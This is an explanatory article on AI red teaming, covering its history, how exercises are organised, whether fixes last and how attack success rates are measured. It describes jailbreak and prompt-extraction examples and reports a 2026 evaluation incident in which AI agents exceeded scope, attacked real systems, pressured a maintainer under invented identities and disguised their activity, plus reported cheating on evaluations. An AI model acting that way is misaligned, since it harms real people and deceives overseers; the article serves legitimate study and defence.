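# AI red teaming: how it is done, how MITRE ATLAS classifies attacks, and whether its findings lead to lasting fixes

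## What AI red teaming is and what counts as a lasting fix

AI red teaming means attacking an AI system, with its owner's permission, to learn how it can fail before someone malicious does. A tester might try to talk a chatbot into giving dangerous instructions, or plant instructions in a web page to see whether an AI assistant that reads the page follows them. A finding is a successful attack that the tester has recorded well enough for others to reproduce. The developer then has to fix the weakness, and how useful the exercise is depends largely on that fix.

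The standard definition of a red team comes from computer security. The security glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes a group "authorized and organized to emulate a potential adversary's attack or exploitation capabilities". The group aims to improve defence by demonstrating what a successful attack would do and what works for the defenders.

In AI, the term has broadened. It often refers to the security of the underlying model, but increasingly, as *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) notes, it also means provoking a model into undesired or incorrect answers. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues quote the 2023 US executive order on AI, since rescinded, which defined AI red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". Under that definition, a discriminatory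 answer is a flaw even if nobody has broken into anything. Microsoft's AI red team plays both attackers and ordinary users who run into a failure by accident. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) suggest that harmful output is probably worse when the user wasn't looking for it.

The term "AI red teaming" covers very different exercises. Feffer and colleagues compared six that companies and organisers had made public, including tests of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2. Some had a single round, while others used the first round to decide where to look next. Only half led to published examples of specific harmful behaviour. The comparison relies on what the organisers disclosed, so it may understate what they did in private. Still, the differences mean that the statement "we red-teamed the model" carries little information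 on its own.

### From war games to language models

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces red teaming to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. During the Cold War the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, ran simulations for the US government in which a red team represented the Soviet Union. Computer security specialists took up the idea once many people began to share one machine. By the 1970s the US government was sending "tiger teams" to break into its own systems.

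Schell (1979), a US Air Force officer who served on those teams, described in *Computer Security* what happened after they reported flaws. One organisation spent substantial effort fixing an operating system whose flaws a tiger team had exposed at the Pentagon, but the team easily got round the fixes. Honeywell then produced a new version of Multics, the system with the best security design Schell had seen, and corrected every implementation flaw the team had reported. The team broke in again through a hole that the corrections had opened.

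Schell concluded that penetrating and patching was a poor way to make a computer secure. New attackers tended to find new holes even after earlier teams had found all they could. The holes came from human oversight in a hard design problem, so the fixes were likely to contain oversights too. He wanted a "security kernel" instead, a small core of software and hardware that controls all access to information. Engineers can check the kernel's design against a mathematical model without having to imagine every attack. Schell was arguing for a research programme that the Air Force had just ended, and he drew only on tests he had taken part in. Still, his account shows that security testers already doubted in the 1970s whether repairs last, decades before red teams began testing language models.

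Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018, at first to look for conventional security holes and for inputs that mislead older kinds of machine-learning model. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) recommended red-team exercises for AI and listed as an open question whether there were ways to get their lessons adopted. AI red teaming spread quickly after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Within a year, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted what was then the largest AI red-teaming exercise, and by October 2024 Microsoft's team had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products.

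### Three things a team can test

One possible target of red teaming is the language model by itself, a large set of numbers, called parameters, that training has adjusted so that the model produces useful text in reply to text. Developers sometimes give expert testers a version without safeguards, which shows what the model could do for a malicious user if every protection failed. The results can determine how much protection the developer adds. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing before release could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

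A second target is the model together with its safeguards, which can include refusal training, classifiers and monitoring. Refusal training changes the model's parameters by training it further on examples in which the right response to a harmful request is to decline. Classifiers are separate models used to decide whether to block a request or an answer. Monitoring means the operator watches how people use the system, often across many conversations, and steps in when a pattern looks like abuse.

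Red teams can also test the whole product, which includes the model and its safeguards, the tools it can operate, the data it can read and the ordinary software that connects them. Weaknesses in the product may have nothing to do with the model. In one operation, Microsoft tested an AI video-processing service that relied on an outdated component. An attacker could exploit that component with a specially made video file and potentially reach the company's internal resources. The service's engineers updated the component and isolated it from the network, as they would have done in any other program.

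A result for one target may not hold for another. An attack that works on a bare model may fail against the product because a filter catches it, and a model that refuses every harmful question may still be part of an email assistant that leaks private messages. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) adds that components safe on their own can be vulnerable in combination, and that engineers can build a secure system from insecure parts if they add the right controls. Its review of 69 papers on conventional red teams and 99 on AI red teams found little overlap between the two. None of the conventional teams had exploited an AI component, and the AI teams reported no scanning for, or exploitation of, ordinary software flaws.

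A useful finding states which version of the model the team attacked and which safeguards were already in place. Feffer and colleagues put these two points near the top of a list of questions for anyone planning a test. Without both facts, nobody can later tell whether an attack failed because the flaw was fixed or only because the set-up was different.

### Why a model is harder to repair than a program

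In an invented example, a garden shop has a chatbot on its website. The shop's instructions to the underlying model include a discount code for newsletter subscribers and an order not to share it with anyone else. A tester claims to be a new employee who has lost the staff handbook, and the chatbot reveals the code.

If an ordinary web page had leaked the code, a programmer would have looked for the faulty line, perhaps a missing check on whether the visitor subscribes. Once added, the check would apply to every visitor, whatever story they told. The chatbot has no such line, because its behaviour arises from billions of parameters acting together, and none of them contains the rule about the code. The developer can train the model on examples of declining such requests, but the training changes many parameters at once. The model may learn to keep the code secret, or it may learn something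 much narrower, such as to be wary of people who mention handbooks. The developer cannot tell which by inspecting the parameters.

The repair therefore has to generalise to inputs that nobody has tried, and sometimes it does. When Microsoft's team tested the company's Phi-3.5 models in Chinese, Spanish and Dutch, refusals carried over surprisingly well, although the developers had done the later stages of training only in English. In another operation, the team tested a model that reads both text and images. It usually refused to produce illegal content when the request came as text, but often complied when the request was inside a picture. A developer could not have predicted either result.

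Even the finding is less definite than a software bug. Bullwinkel and colleagues list what a tester still does not know after a prompt has produced a harmful answer. Models generate text partly by chance, so the same prompt may fail next time, and one success is not enough to estimate how often it works. Nobody can say with confidence why the prompt worked or which other prompts would. People may also disagree about whether the answer was harmful. This disagreement makes it hard to build anything like Schell's kernel, because a proof needs an exact statement of what the system must never do.

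There is also a theoretical limit on what training can fix. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite work showing that, for any output a language model has some chance of producing, a long enough prompt exists that will elicit it. Training can make such prompts rarer and harder to find without removing them. However, the existence of a prompt does not mean that an attacker can find it with a practical amount of effort. This suggests judging a safeguard by how much work an attacker must do to get past it, which is how security engineers already judge most defences.

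AI weaknesses differ from software vulnerabilities in degree. Sinha and colleagues note that a small code change often fixes a software vulnerability, whereas researchers have studied images altered to fool image classifiers for over a decade with little progress on a fix. But they also name software problems that nobody can patch in general, such as Spectre, a class of vulnerabilities in modern processors. The industry responds to these by blocking the attacks it knows of, making others harder and adding further layers of defence. They recommend a similar approach for AI, with the general weakness recorded as a class and each working attack as a separate instance of it. A developer who fixes one attack can then see that the general weakness remains.

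### Four questions about a repair

Whether a repair has worked depends on what one asks of it. Four questions cover most of what matters:

1. Does the system now block the input that the tester reported?
2. Does it block close variants of that input?
3. Does the repair hold against an adaptive attacker, who knows of it and changes the attack in response, and does it survive the next release?
4. What does it cost ordinary users?

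A repair that passes the first three is a lasting fix. Whether it leaves the chatbot useful is a separate question, because a shop can stop its chatbot from ever leaking the code by switching the chatbot off.

Suppose the garden shop tells the model to refuse anyone who mentions a lost handbook. The tester repeats the original message and gets a refusal. That is some progress, but one refusal proves little when answers vary by chance and a visitor can try many times. The fix probably doesn't stop a visitor who claims to be the manager's cousin, or who tells the handbook story in Spanish. The shop could have written a few dozen close variants like these itself before declaring the problem solved.

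Next the shop installs a filter that blocks any outgoing message containing the code. This is a much better repair, because the visitor's story no longer matters. But an adaptive attacker studies the filter instead of reusing the old stories. An attacker who guesses that it looks for the exact code can ask for one letter at a time. A list of variants drawn up before the repair would probably not include that request, since it only makes sense as a response to the filter. Retesting with only old attacks therefore tends to make a new defence look stronger than it is.

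The next release can undo a fix even if no attacker finds a way around it. The shop's supplier may replace the model with a newer one that never had the extra training, or the shop may let the chatbot send emails, which the filter does not check. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) argues that red teaming has to be repeated for this reason, especially after a structural change to the application. The usual precaution is a regression test, in which the developer repeats the attacks from earlier findings on each new version.

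Because attackers are rare, a classifier can block more customers than attackers. Suppose 10,000 people use the chatbot in a day and ten of them are after the code. A classifier that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one per cent of everybody else will block about a hundred customers, including some asking why their own voucher had expired. Blocking legitimate requests is called over-refusal. A stricter threshold would catch more attackers but also block more customers. Repairs can also create new weaknesses, as Honeywell's did, and Majumdar and colleagues count checking for them as part of the repair.

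The shop could better fix this by removing the code from the model's instructions and having the checkout software apply the discount to subscribers. The chatbot then couldn't reveal the code, however clever the question, even if the shop switched to a new model. Subscribers could no longer ask the chatbot for the code, but that seems a minor inconvenience. Where a change like this is possible, the problem can be fixed in ordinary software instead of in the model.

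Developers often can't put what an attacker wants out of the model's reach. An email assistant has to read private email to be useful, and Bullwinkel and colleagues advise assuming that a model may output any private information in its input. Developers also can't move dangerous knowledge into separate software when the model absorbed it in training. They then have to rely on safeguards that make an attack harder, and how hard it must be depends on what the attacker stands to gain. A safeguard that takes an hour to defeat is ample for protecting a garden-shop discount, but it does very little to stop someone seeking help with a biological weapon.

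## How a red-team exercise is organised

A red-team exercise starts with a decision about whom the testers will imitate, because so much depends on who the attacker is. OWASP, a nonprofit best known for its lists of common flaws in web applications, has published a guide to the rest of the work. Its *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026) divides an exercise into eight phases: planning, reconnaissance, attack surface mapping, exploitation, persistence, impact assessment, reporting and remediation.

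Most of these names come from conventional security testing, but they apply reasonably well to the garden shop's chatbot. During reconnaissance, testers find out which model the chatbot runs on and what it can look up. They then map the attack surface by listing every place where an attacker's text could get in, such as the chat window or the product reviews that the chatbot reads. Exploitation is the attack itself. To test persistence, they check whether an attacker could keep influencing the chatbot, perhaps by getting it to store an instruction and act on it a week later. To assess the impact, they work out whether the attacker would gain one discount code or the whole customer database. Reporting and remediation involve the developer as much as the testers, and because OWASP counts remediation as a phase, the exercise continues after the testers hand in their report.

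### Deciding what to attack

A threat model describes what the attacker wants, knows and can reach. The scope sets out which systems the testers may attack and which they must leave alone. A catalogue of known attacks, such as MITRE ATLAS, can help a team notice what it has left out.

In their list of planning questions, Feffer and colleagues distinguish between exercises meant to illustrate a handful of weaknesses, to look for a broad range of them, or to assess the risk from one in particular. The difference matters most when the testers find nothing. A team that wanted a few examples may have run out of time, while a team that spent a month on one weakness has some evidence about how hard it is to exploit. Planners should also decide in advance how much risk they would accept, because a company that picks the threshold after seeing the results can make almost any result acceptable.

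Broad threat models, such as finding "harmful" behaviour, were more common than specific ones in the six public exercises that Feffer and colleagues compared. Developers hoped a broad threat model would produce more varied attacks, since nobody can list all of a model's risks beforehand. But in one Anthropic exercise, some testers with limited time kept returning to the same kind of harm because the model produced it easily.

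### Access and recruitment

Testers can use a model as a paying customer would, receive a version without safeguards, or get the model's parameters. In the exercises that Feffer and colleagues compared, crowdworkers and people at live events worked under time limits and through an API, which lets a program send requests to a model. Subject experts had fewer limits on time and computing. Developers who use language models as attackers usually need full access to the parameters, because they retrain a model in the process.

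How much access testers should have depends on the attacker in the threat model. If testers have less time and knowledge than a real attacker, their failure to break in is weak evidence that the system is secure. Tests on a version without safeguards don't show how hard a customer would have to work to get a harmful answer. Computing limits also affect results. In 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that raising the cap on an AI agent's computing changed how difficult a task it could solve.

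Recruitment also affects the findings. The crowdsourced teams mostly tried to produce harms that were quick to elicit, so harms that take longer may have gone untested. Experts chose different risks and explored them in more detail. But choosing the experts also determines which subjects get attention, so the planning questions cover the team's likely blind spots and what each participant has to gain or lose by taking part.

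### How instructions change the findings

The wording of testers' instructions affects the results. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviews 190 automated methods and 38 exercises with human testers. The instructions ranged from a single sentence to more than 500 words. Some included complete sample attacks, while others never explained what would count as harm. Human testers often got rules about what not to do, whereas attacking models were often told that no ethical constraints applied.

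To measure the effect, the researchers varied the instructions and kept the attacker and its method fixed. They took five real texts, from Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, the AI security company Gray Swan and AISI. A language model rewrote each text for three targets (physical harm, psychological harm and harm to a person's autonomy) at three levels of detail, producing 45 sets of instructions. For physical harm, the vaguest version named only the general category, the middle one specified loss of life, and the most detailed added instructions for making a particular poison.

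An attacking model then wrote 100 prompts for each set, and the researchers tried each prompt on five open-weight models, for a total of 22,500 attacks. The original prompts failed, so an automated procedure refined them over several rounds. A separate model judged whether each attack had worked.

The vaguest and the most detailed descriptions of harm led to a larger share of successful attacks than the descriptions in between. Short and long instructions also did better than medium-length ones. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included examples and less often when they included an explicit definition of harm. The same patterns appeared when the researchers used a frontier model, one of the most capable available, as attacker and target.

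The evidence is better for the level of detail than for the other properties. The researchers varied the level of detail within each text, but length, examples and definitions mostly came with the five original texts. An apparent effect of a definition could therefore come from something else in the same text. The attackers were also all models, although the original texts were written for people. A higher success rate doesn't necessarily mean a better exercise either, since a team could get one by exploiting the same easy weakness repeatedly.

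Feffer, Qian and colleagues argue that nobody can interpret red-team results without knowing what instructions the testers were given. That seems right for success rates, but it is less true of a single reproducible finding, which shows a weakness whatever the instructions were.

### Testing, recording and handover

Testing mostly consists of trying an attack, reading the answer and adjusting. In the exercises that Feffer, Qian and colleagues reviewed, this lasted from thirty minutes to two weeks. In some exercises one person did everything, while others had separate people to attack, judge the answers and write up the results. Separating these roles is useful because attackers have a reason to judge their own success generously.

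Good records include failed attacks. Without them, a developer who reads about ten successful attacks can't tell whether the team made twenty attempts or twenty thousand. When the target is an agent, the team also has to record every action the agent took through its tools, because the harmful step may not appear in its final answer. Detailed records can also help people outside the company test their own models, and Anthropic released all 38,961 attacks from one exercise for this purpose.

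When the testers hand over their findings, someone has to take responsibility for the repair. Feffer and colleagues list questions for this stage, including who will carry out the repair, how anyone will check that it works, and who is accountable. They also ask who may read the testers' report and when, and they ask for a justification if any details are withheld.

### Who does the testing

Companies can use their own staff, outside testers or software to red-team their AI systems. These arrangements differ in how much the testers depend on the developer, what they can see and who controls publication of the findings.

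| Arrangement | Independence from the developer | Usual access | Who decides what to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house team | None; the testers are employees | The widest, including unreleased models and internal systems | The developer |
| Contracted experts | Partial; the developer picks and pays them | An API, sometimes a version without safeguards | Depends on the contract |
| Embedded assessors | Separate organisations working inside the company | Employee-like at Anthropic; within an agreed scope at OpenAI | The assessor, with limits on confidential details |
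| Government institutes | Separate, but reliant on the developer's cooperation before release | Can include unreleased models and disabled safeguards | The institute |
| Public competitions | Outsiders take part, but the organiser sets the tasks | An API, for a limited time | Usually the organiser |
| Bounties | Outsiders take part, but the developer decides what earns a reward | Usually the same as a customer's | Depends on the programme's terms |
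| Automated tools | Depends on who runs them | From an API to the full parameters | Whoever runs them |

In-house teams know the product best but may share its designers' assumptions. To widen its own team's view, Microsoft has brought in universities, independent researchers and experts from different regions through an External Red Team Alliance, which Siva Kumar presented in *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (July 2026). Regional experts could help with languages and customs that a central team doesn't know. However, outside expertise doesn't make a test independent if the company still chooses the testers and controls what they can say.

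Competitions and bounties attract people a company would not have thought to hire. But participants earn rewards by meeting the rules' definition of success, so they may have little reason to pursue a risk that is slow to test. Automated tools can repeat thousands of attacks on every new version at low cost, though a person still has to choose what to test for.

Government institutes can draw on secret intelligence about threats, an advantage AISI cited when explaining its early work. AISI works with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and in July 2026 it and its US counterpart, CAISI, published a joint assessment of the hacking abilities of the Chinese model Kimi K3. The institutes also exchange methods. Their international network, whose ten members include Japan, Kenya and the European Union, completed its first best-practice guidance that month, according to AISI's *International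 evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

Much of this testing depends on companies agreeing to it, which gives the institutes that do it some reason to avoid antagonising them. AISI describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary, and its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says it does not seek to impose requirements on developers. In the United States, the White House settled the details of a programme for testing models' hacking abilities in August 2026, but *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that companies can choose whether to take part.

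Two recent arrangements try to give outsiders a more secure position. In October 2026 Anthropic announced, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had received access much like an employee's. Anthropic compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

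OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. Unlike bank examiners, who have legal powers, these assessors rely on an agreement with the company they are examining. Even so, a right to publish makes it harder for a company to quietly ignore an embarrassing finding.

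### Whether anyone has to act on the results

Feffer and colleagues doubted in 2024 that red teaming, as companies described it in public, could do what governments expected of it. The 2023 US executive order mentioned the practice eight times but did not specify which risks it should catch, who should take part or how to manage the results. Actual exercises often had vague purposes too, and the decisions they informed varied widely. After also reading public comments to NIST, the researchers concluded that talk of red teaming did more to reassure regulators than to solve a problem. They accepted that companies might use red teaming well in private, but said that presenting it as a remedy for every risk came close to "security theater".

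Newer manuals and agreements address part of this criticism. OWASP's process starts with planning and ends with remediation, and it asks for reproducible findings and measurable outcomes. Embedded assessors can tell the public if a company fails to act on their findings. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) lists the decisions its safety tests inform: whether a model is ready for release, which safeguards go with it, and what the next round of safety training should address.

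Because findings only "inform" the decision, a company can read one, weigh it and release the model anyway. Companies can also ignore OWASP's manual, which is only guidance, and a right to publish findings does not include the power to stop a release. The criticism that exercises have vague purposes has become somewhat weaker since 2024, at least for teams that follow such a manual. The complaint that results need not change anything still applies to most of these arrangements.

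### When the test itself causes harm

A badly contained test can harm people who never agreed to take part. In late July 2026, AISI was measuring how well AI agents could break into a simulated network and retrieve hidden data. It gave the agents access to the real internet so they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It also switched off the classifiers that normally block hacking, to see the models' full abilities. Both choices were common in such tests.

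According to AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026), agents went beyond the permitted scope in 10 of 122 runs. They took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and used several invented identities to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the change. One agent also left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. AISI found no real-world harm from these incidents,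 but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

The activity began on 25 July, and nobody noticed until 28 July, when general security monitoring picked up data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI then stopped the runs within an hour. It had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. AISI had some warning that agents would take unintended routes, because on 21 July it had reported cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability.

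Part of the problem was an incomplete scope. The instructions named the networks the agents were allowed to attack and several systems that were off limits, but according to OpenAI (2026), the instructions didn't explain what the agents could do on the open internet. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the task without leaving the scope. But agents misbehaved in other runs despite having everything they needed, so the prompt can't be the whole explanation. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and, by its own account, was too slow to reconsider as models became more capable.

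A clearer rule might have helped, but probably wouldn't have been enough. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in simulation for AISI. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated too. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other developers' models gave similar results.

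In another set of accidents, testers wrongly believed they had blocked internet access. Irregular, a company that tests models for OpenAI, told the agents they were offline, but a configuration error had connected them. The name of an imaginary target happened to match a real web address, and a model broke into the real site. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained access to real systems through a similar error, all in tests built by one outside partner.

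Anthropic found three of these by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The fourth was in a batch that the search had missed and that staff came across while gathering transcripts to share with METR. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no further incidents as serious.

AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests. By 1 October it had tightened its controls on internet access, introduced monitoring during tests and changed how it designs them, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Most testing then resumed. Open internet access is no longer standard in its hacking tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Restricting access may make an agent look less dangerous than it is, because real attackers can use the whole internet. AISI hopes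 to keep its tests realistic enough by controlling connections individually.

OpenAI promised to review how it agrees on scope with outside testers, when it allows internet access or weaker safeguards, and what should make a test stop. The US radio station WDEZ reported that Anthropic built a classifier to detect attempts to escape a test environment, block them and end the task.

Australian government guidance from November 2026, *Securing AI testing environments*, advises testers to draw up a threat model of the agent itself, covering how it could misuse its tools, permissions and network access. It recommends using passwords and keys that expire quickly and rehearsing an emergency shutdown, and it warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. AISI (2026) likewise concluded that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

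AISI has since begun testing for this kind of behaviour. In September 2026 it reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks through other people's software more often than the company's earlier models did.

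## How attack results are measured

An attack success rate of 20% may mean that one attempt in five worked, or that at least one attempt worked on one target in five. A target is usually one harmful request that the tester wants a model to answer, or one task that an attacker wants an agent to carry out. If a tester makes 100 attempts at each of ten harmful requests and succeeds exactly once on each, the success rate is 1% per attempt and 100% per target.

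In a competition run by Gray Swan, 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts to hijack AI agents built on 13 models. Dziemian (2026) reports the share of attempts that succeeded against each model. At least one attempt succeeded against every model.

### Repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. When p is 1%, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is about 63%. A repair that cuts p to 0.1% lowers this to about 10%, but an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts again has about a 63% chance.

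| Chance of success per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (before the repair) | 9.6% | 63.4% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% (after the repair) | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |

The fix makes the attacker do ten times as much work. That may be enough against someone typing by hand, but it is much less of an obstacle to a program that sends thousands of requests overnight.

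Researchers can also make an attack look better by allowing it more attempts. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a published comparison in which a new jailbreak method scored 89% and an older one 31%. The new method got 392 tries at each request and needed one success, while the older method got a single try. With 392 tries, even a 1% chance per try gives a 98% chance of at least one success. In the paper's own experiment, sending one model each harmful request 50 times, without any jailbreak, succeeded at least once for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had reached 88% on that model, although a different judge scored the answers.

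Some researchers count a target as broken only if every attempt succeeds. *The Great Pretender* (2026) uses this definition to measure how dependable an attack is. Under this definition, the success rate falls as the number of attempts rises. For example, an attack that works 90% of the time succeeds ten times in a row only about 35% of the time.

An attack can still have some chance of success even if every attempt so far has failed. As a rule of thumb, if n independent attempts all fail, the success probability is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. For the 6,000 failed prompt-injection attempts discussed on Simon Willison's Weblog (2026), that limit is 0.05%. If the probability were that high, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success in about 1,400 tries. The limit also applies only to attacks like those already tried, and Willison warns that a more sophisticated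 attacker might get through.

### When attempts are not independent

Success rates often climb more slowly with repeated attempts than the formula predicts. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that a single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol worked 3.1% of the time, and at least one of 15 attempts worked 20.0% of the time, compared with the formula's prediction of about 38%. For an older model, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports success rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100, where the formula predicts 99%.

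A likely reason is that some targets are much easier than others. If ten out of 100 requests have a 10% chance of getting through on each attempt and the other ninety never work, the average chance is 1%. After 100 attempts at each request, about ten will have gotten through, not the 63 that the formula predicts from the average. Using an average in the formula therefore overstates how many targets an attacker will break.

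*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) estimates how widely an attempt's chance of success varies between requests, using a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between zero and one. Under this model, the share of requests still unbroken after N attempts shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(−α), where α is small when many requests have a chance close to zero. If α is 0.4, making ten times as many attempts cuts the unbroken share to about 40% of what it was.

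Using 100 attempts per request, the paper's method predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler estimate. Which of two attacks works better can also depend on the number of attempts. In the paper's tests against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack did worse than another on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. Likewise, the repair that looks best at one attempt may not be the best at a hundred.

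Attempts on the same target can also affect each other. An attacker who learns from each refusal has a better chance on the next attempt. A developer who suspends suspicious accounts may end the attack early. If a model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, repeating the prompt doesn't improve the attacker's chances.

### Who decides whether an attack worked

People can read each answer and decide whether it gives the attacker what they wanted, but they make mistakes and don't always agree. The research organisation FAR.AI had its own red-teamers label 600 answers for its *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026). Without seeing either verdict, reviewers then rechecked the 84 answers on which the red-teamer and an automated judge had disagreed, and overturned the human label in 18.

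Having people read every answer is too slow for a test with tens of thousands of attempts, so most large tests use a language model or a trained classifier as the judge. A false positive is a failed attack that the judge counts as a success, perhaps because the answer starts helpfully but contains nothing useful. A false negative is a successful attack that the judge misses, such as one where the answer opens with a refusal and then supplies the dangerous information. Some judge models also refuse to process harmful text, so *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) used an uncensored model in its comparison of six judging methods.

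Judging methods can give very different results on the same answers. *JailMeter* (2026) compared eight and found that one missed about three-quarters of the real jailbreaks. Another caught nearly all of them, but about 71% of the answers it flagged were false alarms.

Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for how a judge's errors affect the measured success rate. If the true success rate is α (not the exponent above), the measured rate will average TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α). TPR is the share of real successes that the judge catches, and FPR is the share of failures that it counts as successes.

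Suppose a judge correctly identifies 90% of successful attacks and wrongly flags 5% of failed ones. If a repair cuts the true attack success rate from 10% to 1%, the measured rate falls from 13.5% to about 5.9%, so a tenfold improvement looks like slightly more than a halving. Repeated attempts make the problem worse. If the judge independently flags 5% of harmless answers, it has a 99% chance of reporting at least one success in 100 attempts, even when all 100 answers are harmless.

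*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found this kind of inflation. One automated judge had flagged 6,642 answers from four open-weight models as harmful, but human labelers rated only about 22% of them harmful. On a balanced selection of these answers, other judge models did little better than chance. In one comparison, an attack that could make up to 10,000 tries per request had the highest success rate, but had the lowest once the researchers corrected for false positives.

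These cases were unusually hard because the first judge had already removed the obvious refusals. The judges would presumably do better on a normal mixture of answers. But the study also weakens the case for panels, which are useful only if the judges make different mistakes. On some kinds of request, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong.

Errors can also make a success rate too low. FAR.AI's automated judge agreed with the corrected human labels on 89% of answers and wrongly flagged only 2.3% of failed attacks as successful, but it missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) proposes a method that deliberately trades more missed successes for fewer false alarms. That tradeoff seems reasonable for comparing attacks, but it is riskier for a developer deciding whether a model is safe to release.

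A high attack success rate also shows little about a model's safety when the test requests are not clearly harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a set of 160 supposedly harmful requests, which included one for tips on using adult dating apps. Models answered between 31% and 52% of the set without any attack.

### The HackAgent evaluation

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 on 7,826 harmful requests, and later added Fable 5.1. Franco used HackAgent, an open-source tool that runs automated attacks on AI models. A scoring model first picked out apparent successes. Five judge models from five companies then reviewed them, and Franco counted an attack as successful only if at least four judges agreed.

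An "attempt" in this evaluation is one complete attack on one request, which can involve many messages. Its success rate per attempt is therefore not the chance that a single message works. Franco ran two kinds of attack in full against all three models, making 15,652 attempts on each. The judges confirmed 902 successes against Opus 4.8, 426 against Fable 5 and 1,282 against Fable 5.1. The success rates depend heavily on how many judges had to agree:

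| Judges who must agree | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 5 | 10.39% | 4.45% | 9.91% |
| At least 3 of 5 | 8.68% | 3.53% | 9.35% |
| At least 4 of 5 (Franco's rule) | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| All 5 | 1.37% | 0.82% | 4.11% |

Fable 5 had the lowest rate under every rule, so that result is fairly convincing. Whether Opus 4.8 or Fable 5.1 did worst depends on the rule. Of all the attempts the judges reviewed, the most lenient judge confirmed 66.5% and the strictest confirmed 20.0%.

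Franco describes the rates as lower bounds, because the panel never saw successes that the scoring model had missed. But nobody has checked the panel's verdicts against human judgments on a large scale, so some of the confirmed successes may be false positives.

Part of Fable 5's advantage came from returning no answer in about 44% of attempts, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8. When Franco counted only answered attempts, one kind of attack worked about equally well on both models (9.7% and 10.1%), but the other still worked much less often on Fable 5 (0.7%, compared with 3.1% on Opus 4.8). Returning no answer does stop an attack, but all the requests in the test were meant to be harmful, so the results don't show how often Fable 5 would also fail to answer legitimate users.

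### Measuring the attacker's effort

A success rate is a poor measure of how hard an attack was to invent. Some testers therefore measure the effort needed to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that works on most harmful requests in a domain.

One measure is how long experts take to find a universal jailbreak. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two systems released six months apart. The institute's specialists needed ten minutes for one and more than seven hours for the other. A jailbreak counted as successful if the model complied with most requests, even if its answers were inaccurate. These specialists know the published methods, and AISI expects that a novice would need far longer. However, a novice who finds a working jailbreak on a forum needs hardly any time.

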